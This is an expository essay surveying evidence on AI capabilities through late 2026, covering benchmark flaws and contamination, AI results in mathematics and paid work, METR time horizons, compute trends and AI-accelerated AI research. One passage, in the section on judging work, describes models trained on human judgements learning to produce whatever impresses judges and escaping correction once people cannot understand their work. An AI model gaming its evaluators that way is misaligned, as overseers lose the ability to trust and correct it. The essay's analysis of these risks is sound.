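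Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, a software engineering test made up of real problems from public software projects. The AI changes the code, and the project's own automatic tests check whether the change works. Developers often reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had reviewed, where the best systems scored about 80%.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these results. Its researchers had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found material flaws in 82 (59.4%). Some tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

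Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. If only a model that had seen the answers could pass the 82 flawed problems, any other model could score at most 83.6% on all 500. A model that scored 80% would then have solved nearly every problem it could, and one that scored 95% would almost certainly have seen some of the answers. This limit is not exact, because a model might pass some flawed problems by luck. The 59.4% also does not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be flawed.

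A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses some code that is not public. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that leaked answers do not explain the whole difference, because the new problems are also longer and harder.

Developers can also improve a score without improving the model much. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, some developers privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a developer enters 20 equally good versions and chance moves each rating up or down by about 10 points, the best of the 20 will appear about 19 points better than it is. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

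Their criticism is a good reason to distrust any single public score, but it cannot account for all the progress. The official ARC-AGI-3 results come from private games, so models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Developers may have trained models on similar games, which would make the results less impressive, but the models would still have had to work out the rules of each new game.

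### Which gaps remain

The leading systems of late 2026 have closed two gaps that were obvious in early 2025. They can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and they can explore a simple new game, discover its goal and win it with fewer actions than most people. But they still cost much more than people do. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the private games at a cost of $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 per game, including the bonus for finishing.

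Performance in less tidy situations is much harder to judge. The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize cites these limits to explain why it does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, calls the results impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but suspects that the model will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He thinks the most important unknown is how robustly it can build models of new environments.

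The other major gap is lasting learning, which Genewein and colleagues also list as a weakness. Saved notes help a system remember facts, but people who learn a trade improve through practice in ways they often cannot fully write down. A test of this ability would have to follow a system for months and check whether its work improved.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. This question is close to the one behind the abstraction barrier. The ability will be difficult to test with puzzles, because a puzzle's designer has to know at least one solution in advance.

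## AI results on open problems and in paid work

Open problems avoid this limit because whoever sets one needs only to be able to recognise a solution. Success on them is also less likely to come from memorised answers, although a problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems that Paul Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years before the list was updated.

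### Hundreds of results in one release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems from across mathematics. Most took a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that this much thinking costs very roughly $100 to $1,000.

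One result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly prime numbers are spaced. If it is true, certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. The number of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that bound is about 10^21, compared with about 10^12 under the full hypothesis.

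Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis working with Claude. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt by Claude that still improved a known bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. The hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that people had solved one of them by the start of 2026 and that AI helped with two more during the year.

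### What a success rate of 9% means

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model produced full or partial results on 372 of them, a success rate of 9.3%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the total. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. Even if the withdrawals left three problems with no result, the success rate would fall only to 9.2%.

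A score of 9.3% is more impressive here than on an ordinary exam because this one contained only questions that people had failed to answer. Comparing AI with people on this basis is still not entirely fair to people, because leading experts have spent years on some open problems but almost no one has worked on others.

At a rate of 9.3%, someone who needs one particular problem solved cannot count on the model. The rate is also a poor guide to what more attempts would achieve. If the model had an independent 9.3% chance on every problem each time it tried, ten attempts at each would solve about 62% of them. If it could always solve the same 9.3% and never the rest, more attempts would add nothing. The actual result would probably be somewhere in between. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, but the two figures are hard to compare without knowing how difficult each set of problems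 was.

A low success rate also makes checking more important. If 1% of the roughly 3,600 failures had produced a convincing but false proof, about 36 of the roughly 400 results would have been false. For this reason, mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By 10 October, 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean proof.

### The problems mathematicians discuss most

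OpenAI chose which problems to try, so its results may exaggerate how much of mathematics AI can handle. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reduces this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, helped resolve 32 of the top 100 within six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. At this pace, the remaining 68 would be resolved in about 13 months, but they are probably harder on average.

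One sceptical explanation is that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, since it can search a vast number of strange objects for one that breaks a rule. djbinder found no support for this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Their share of OpenAI's October results was similar, at 78 out of 372.

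One of the most impressive AI results is a counterexample about invariant subspaces. A linear operator moves the points of a space in a regular way. An invariant subspace is a flat part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. For example, if an operator stretches a sheet of paper sideways, points on the horizontal axis stay on that axis. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers, every linear operator maps at least one line into itself.

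Hilbert spaces have lengths and angles, and can have infinitely many dimensions. For decades, nobody knew whether every bounded operator (one that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor) on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without such a subspace, but only in more general spaces. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper in which an unreleased version of Claude constructs such an operator on a Hilbert space. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

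*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the Lean proof through three separate checking programs. The auditors also compared the formal statement with the original problem, because a proof can pass a computer check even if it proves the wrong theorem. When they removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the statement false, the proof no longer passed. The claimed counterexample contradicts two manuscripts from 2023, one of them by Enflo, which argued that every operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace.

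### How new the ideas are

Some of these proofs depend heavily on methods that people invented. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says it appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The October paper on the zeta function likewise describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

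This resembles the experiments in which a model combined facts that no single teacher knew, but at a far higher level. It shows that the abstraction barrier, if it exists, still allows a great deal of superhuman mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the barrier does not exist, because the models started with centuries of human concepts. But people also reuse what they know. Sauer, who called the solutions deeply creative, says that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

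### Algorithms and cryptography

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding minimum spanning trees. Given a list of possible cables between towns and their prices, for example, the method finds the cheapest set that connects every town. It does this in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of cables. No method can do fundamentally better, because every method has to read the whole list. An algorithm from 1995 already achieved linear time on average by making random choices, but whether linear time was possible without random choices had remained open.

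Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes three researchers as saying that the main ideas in their work were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. This nearly reverses the partnership that Licklider imagined.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength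 of 128 bits would cut the work from about 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

The experts who reviewed HAWK had been looking for this kind of flaw, so the attack is unusually direct evidence of an AI system outdoing a group of specialists. However, the experts did not work as one organised team, and a researcher worked with the model throughout.

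### Tasks from paid jobs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests AI systems on more ordinary paid work. It covers nine large sectors of the American economy and 44 occupations within them that people do mostly on computers, including law, nursing, accounting and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a care plan. One professional completed each task, and other experts in the same occupation compared the result with an AI system's version without knowing which was which.

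The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%, because ties count in its favour. If t is the share of ties, the score for equal quality is

(1 + t) / 2

The score counts both wins and ties, so a model equal to the professionals would score 60% if 20% of comparisons were ties. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, so the professionals were ahead. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 83%. A model with that score would lose to professionals more often than it beat them only if more than 66% of comparisons were ties.

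*GDPval* tests a part of each job that favours AI models, with clear instructions, the necessary files and a single submission. A lawyer also has to find out what the client wants, ask for missing documents and respond when the other side changes its position. In one experiment, a model did worse when researchers removed some of the context from the instructions.

The *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects that clients had paid for, including product animations, architectural plans, data analysis and small video games. The freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average, and the median price was $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5, released a month later, succeeded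 on nine.

These results seem to contradict the *GDPval* scores from the same period because the two tests involved different kinds of work. Many freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, and one corrupted file or missing part could make the client reject the whole project. Most *GDPval* work consisted of documents, spreadsheets and slides. All these models are several generations old, so their scores are better read as a minimum for late 2026 than as an estimate of current systems' abilities.

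### Projects that last for weeks

The translation of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks is one sign that AI systems can now keep a long project going. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes an earlier project in which 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a processor can run. After about 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in costs, the compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

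Carlini wrote little of the code but put a lot of effort into the tests. When the copies got stuck on Linux, he let them compare their compiler with an established one to find which files theirs got wrong. The result ran correctly but was inefficient, and by the end new features often broke old ones.

Running a business provides no such tests. A shop's profit is a measure of success, but it arrives slowly and depends on luck, the weather and the customers, so it is hard to tell which decision caused a loss. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). Customers talked Claude into discounts, and it sold some goods below cost and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online. The shop lost money. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly avoided loss-making weeks, but staff could still persuade them to make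 bad deals.

### Physical work

Driving is the physical task with the best evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same four American cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Rapaport recommended this kind of comparison. The figure is imprecise because serious crashes are rare. The researchers also work for Waymo or with it. The taxis drive only in areas that Waymo has prepared for, whereas a person with a licence can rent a car and drive in an unfamiliar country.

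Robots that handle objects have a shorter record. In *A VLA that Learns from Experience* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained robots first on human demonstrations and then on their own practice, with corrections from human operators. Practice more than doubled the rate at which they completed some of the hardest tasks. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

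These results are evidence against the claim that machines cannot learn skills people cannot describe. But the researchers trained the robots separately for each task, while a café worker can also mop the floor, calm an angry customer and notice that the milk smells wrong.

### Where people still choose and judge

AI is well suited to proofs and code partly because they are easy to check, which helps both during reinforcement learning and afterwards. On a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, a Claude model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about systems of polynomials. Others had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). Checking such a counterexample only requires calculating a quantity called the Jacobian determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output.

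Failing to prove a theorem also harms nobody, so a model that succeeds 9% of the time is very valuable in mathematics. A surgeon with that success rate would lose their licence. In most paid work, a system has to succeed nearly every time or recognise when it has failed.

People also still choose most of the problems. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes a new way of working in which someone finds a conjecture that a respected mathematician liked enough to publish, pastes it into a model with a few words of encouragement, and waits an hour or two. The encouragement may matter, since Claude at first doubted its own result on the zeta function and continued only after Anthropic staff urged it on. The mathematician who published the conjecture has already done part of the work by finding a question that is precise, unsolved and worth answering. Many of Erdős's problems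 were ambiguous until Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told The Washington Post in mid-2026 that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but that this is probably not an interesting question. No program can check whether a question is interesting. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open problems sorted by significance, based on the opinions of mathematicians. Even checking the answers by program takes considerable work, because Epoch AI has to write a separate program for each problem.

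A person's role after the proof may also shrink. In August, people worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts for ten earlier results, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, which no one can read in full. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some. He adds that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI.

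AI's success seems to be spreading to work that is harder to check. Its score on *GDPval*, as judged by human experts, rose from 47.6% to 83% in about six months. The near-tie with professional forecasters is further evidence, although forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. There is much less evidence of success in work whose quality becomes clear only after months, such as managing a team or running a company. An expert can compare two business plans in an hour but may prefer the one that would fail.

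## Trends in AI progress and where they could break

A score like the one on *GDPval* cannot exceed 100%, so it is little help in projecting progress over many years. Researchers instead use measures without an upper limit. Two of the most common are the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete and the amount of computation behind those systems.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the first measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

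1. Professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people take one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
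4. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives a doubling time.

One can write the curve in the third step as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has a 20% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is then only 30 minutes.

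The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

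In 2025 METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Those rates amount to about sevenfold and seventeenfold growth a year, compared with 3.6-fold on the original trend.

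| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case progress was speeding up. Within two months, the prediction looked much too low.

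The choice of trend greatly changes the forecast. Going from 12 hours to 2,000, roughly a year of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings, or about four years at the 2019 to 2025 rate and less than two at the rate since 2024.

### How far to trust the time horizon

The estimates became less precise as models improved, because few tasks were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

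Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task took twice as long as METR estimated, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for such errors. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. None of the variations tested whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the most able people. If it did, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

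A tenfold increase in task length also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Models covered the second stretch quickly too, so the finding does not indicate a slowdown, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the early part of the curve.

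The largest doubt is whether this progress extends to tasks without clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's original tasks have both, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their progress on verifiable tasks remained exponential. Epoch AI likewise found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. A time horizon of a month would show that AI can carry out a well-specified month-long project, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI can decide which project to start.

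### Effective compute

The second measure concerns what goes into AI rather than what comes out. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly growth rates. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms reach the same result with a third of the computation:

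1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, which would mean ten billion times as much effective compute after a decade. This projection is sensitive to the estimates behind it. Another estimate they cite puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year instead of threefold, which alone would make the total 32 times larger after five years.

The three rates also depend on one another. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer with the type of network it replaced. The transformer was about six times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations, 28 times as efficient at 10^17, and, by extrapolation, about 91 times as efficient at the scale where researchers introduced it in 2017. Because the advantage grew with scale, some of the gain from algorithms would probably disappear if spending on chips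 stopped growing.

Predicting AI ability requires knowing how it scales with effective compute, as well as how fast effective compute will grow. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, tenfold growth a year produces linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between.

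Recent figures show how loose the connection can be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss is roughly a model's average surprisal on text, so a lower loss means better prediction. The table shows four OpenAI models, with figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The index is Anthropic's version of a scale that combines results from many tests.

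| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models, but o1 and o3 scored higher on the index. Prediction loss measures only the first stage of training, and o1 and o3 gained much of their ability from the reinforcement learning that followed.

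### Why a good fit does not settle the future

Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. The table compares an exponential curve with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 1,000. Both start at 1, and time is measured in doublings of the exponential curve.

| Doublings | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
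| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five doublings, the exponential and the S-curve differ by 3%, which no one could detect in data as noisy as METR's. Even after ten, they differ only by a factor of two, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. METR has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling, so it does not fit S-curves. This is a sensible reason to describe the data with an exponential, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

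Whether AI progress is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI ability has units that each represent the same amount. For example, the best chess programs gained about 47 Elo points a year after 2006, which is linear growth, but the same gain multiplied their odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.3 each year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, so the shape of a curve cannot by itself show that AI progress is about to accelerate or stall.

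A better way to judge a trend is to ask what keeps it going and what could stop it. The human brain reaches human general ability on about 20 watts and with far less text than a language model uses, so a shortage of power or text cannot be an absolute barrier to reaching that level. Such a shortage could still stop current methods. Above the human level, no working example shows that an obstacle can be overcome.

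### Running out of data, money or energy

Larger models need more text to train on. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If developers split that increase evenly between larger models and more text, the amount of text they need doubles every year. A reserve ten times the size of the current training data would then last a little over three years.

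Developers can replace some of the missing text with data that models generate by practising in simulations or acting in the world. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that the real shortage is of independent confirmation that the generated data is true. A data shortage could therefore hold AI below human level in work that leaves few written records and has no reliable check, such as comforting a grieving relative. The shortage has not prevented rapid progress in mathematics and programming.

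Money is a firmer limit on the present trend. If a company spent $10 billion on chips this year and increased its spending 2.5-fold every year, its annual spending would reach about $95 trillion in a decade, close to the output of today's world economy. Spending growth has to slow long before then. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. So far the expansion has continued, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

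Even if spending stopped growing, AI would become cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year, so work costing $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. They acknowledge that more advanced systems may need far more computation, which would offset some savings.

Cost is thus unlikely to keep machines below human general ability permanently, especially if Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right and a single chip can do as much computation as a brain. Cost could matter more for artificial superintelligence, which may require millions of copies working at once.

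### Research that gets harder

The easiest discoveries in a field tend to come first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad cites findings like this to argue against an intelligence explosion. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of machines would have to speed up research by more than the rising difficulty slows it down, many times in a row.

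The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Chips improved exponentially for decades because the number of researchers grew by about 7% a year. AI could increase research labour much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Whether this growth is enough to sustain progress depends on how quickly AI research becomes harder, which may be much faster than in chip design.

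More labour also helps less if researchers are short of something else, such as computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some advances need large amounts of computation to develop, because testing them requires training big models. Others need many chips for a short time. A million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they had no chips to test their ideas on.

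Rising difficulty can slow progress at any level. Researchers know that human-level general ability is possible, but improvements beyond it may be extremely hard to find or may not exist.

### Judging the work and waiting for results

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good work from bad. When people judge the work, a model may learn to produce whatever impresses them, and once they can't understand its work, they can no longer correct it. This problem should be worst above the human level, since experts can usually recognise good work in their own field. It also slows progress below that level wherever experts disagree or results take years. METR's finding that models still cannot design a useful test of AI is consistent with this.

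Long tasks make the problem worse. Ding and Wang give the example of an agent that buys goods in six steps, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole purchase works only 53% of the time (0.9^6). If the agent notices each failure and can retry once, each step works 99% of the time and the whole purchase 94% of the time, but the agent needs feedback to notice a failure.

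Some feedback does not depend on human judges, such as whether a proof is valid, a forecast comes true, or a drug shrinks a tumour. A machine could keep learning from such results long after people stopped understanding its reasoning, but in medicine and most other sciences it would have to wait for the results.

The cost of waiting is easy to calculate. If a fraction p of a project consists of thinking and a machine thinks s times as fast as people do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

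1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up 80% of a project's time and a machine thinks 100 times as fast as a human, the project finishes 4.8 times as fast. An infinitely fast machine would only raise that to 5, because the other 20% of the time would remain. Running experiments in parallel, simulating them or choosing them better can reduce the time spent waiting for results, though some processes, such as a child growing up, can't be sped up.

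Waiting for experiments cannot keep machines below human general ability, because people have to wait too, but it does limit how far machines can get ahead. Suppose a machine is meant to beat the 2010 experts in a tenth of the time. It cannot do so on any problem where more than a tenth of the experts' time goes to waiting that the machine would also have to do.

### Limits of the present training method

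If progress stalls below human general ability, perhaps the most likely reason is that today's training method cannot produce everything a person can do. Predicting text and practising tasks with checkable answers may never teach models to learn lastingly on the job or, if the abstraction barrier is real, to form new basic concepts. Models could then keep improving at proofs and code but still be unable to replace an experienced head teacher. Genewein and colleagues think the current approach may equally well continue without major obstacles until the end of the decade or reach its natural limits by then.

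New AI methods have repeatedly replaced old ones, which is some reason to expect progress to continue when a method stalls. The transformer replaced earlier networks, and reinforcement learning produced large gains between GPT-4o and o3 while pretraining loss barely moved. A long exponential trend may be a series of S-curves, each starting before the last one flattens. But this history may overstate the chance of finding the next method, because it includes only the searches that succeeded. The brain shows that some method can produce human general ability, but it doesn't guarantee that engineers will find one in three years rather than 40.

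### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is the main way progress could accelerate. I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965, but researchers could not measure it until recently.

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures behind this:

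- METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.
- Scores on Anthropic's capability index grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).
- With models from all developers included, the factor was 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

If AI accounts for 80% of an increase in pace from 1 to 2, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training.

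The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or the company may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Outsiders cannot easily check either explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from the assessment that METR observed no bottleneck strong enough to prevent further acceleration, but notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redacted parts.

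Better algorithms are one of the main things such a loop could produce. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credited them with much of the recent gain in AI ability, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). McCandlish also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and said that people often overestimate the figure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports this disclosure and adds that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, the latest of which, from November, scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers still need computing power to discover and test better algorithms, even when the final training run is modest.

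This leaves open how far better algorithms could take AI if computing power stopped growing. Many of them help only in large training runs, so past gains may overstate what a laboratory could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but expects the effect to be small. Companies probably measure their algorithms' gains every few months, which is too short a time for growth in computing power to distort the result much.

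### The threshold at which gains sustain themselves

A loop can speed up research without leading to an explosion, just as an infection can spread to a few people and then die out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper from September, works out the condition that separates the two cases. It uses a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

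R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an advance in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next generation of systems, and σ is how much harder the advance makes further progress. If an advance could raise productivity by 8%, and three quarters of that benefit survives, and further progress becomes 4% harder, then R is 0.75 × 8 / 4 = 1.5, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If further progress becomes 12% harder instead, R is 0.5 and the gains fade.

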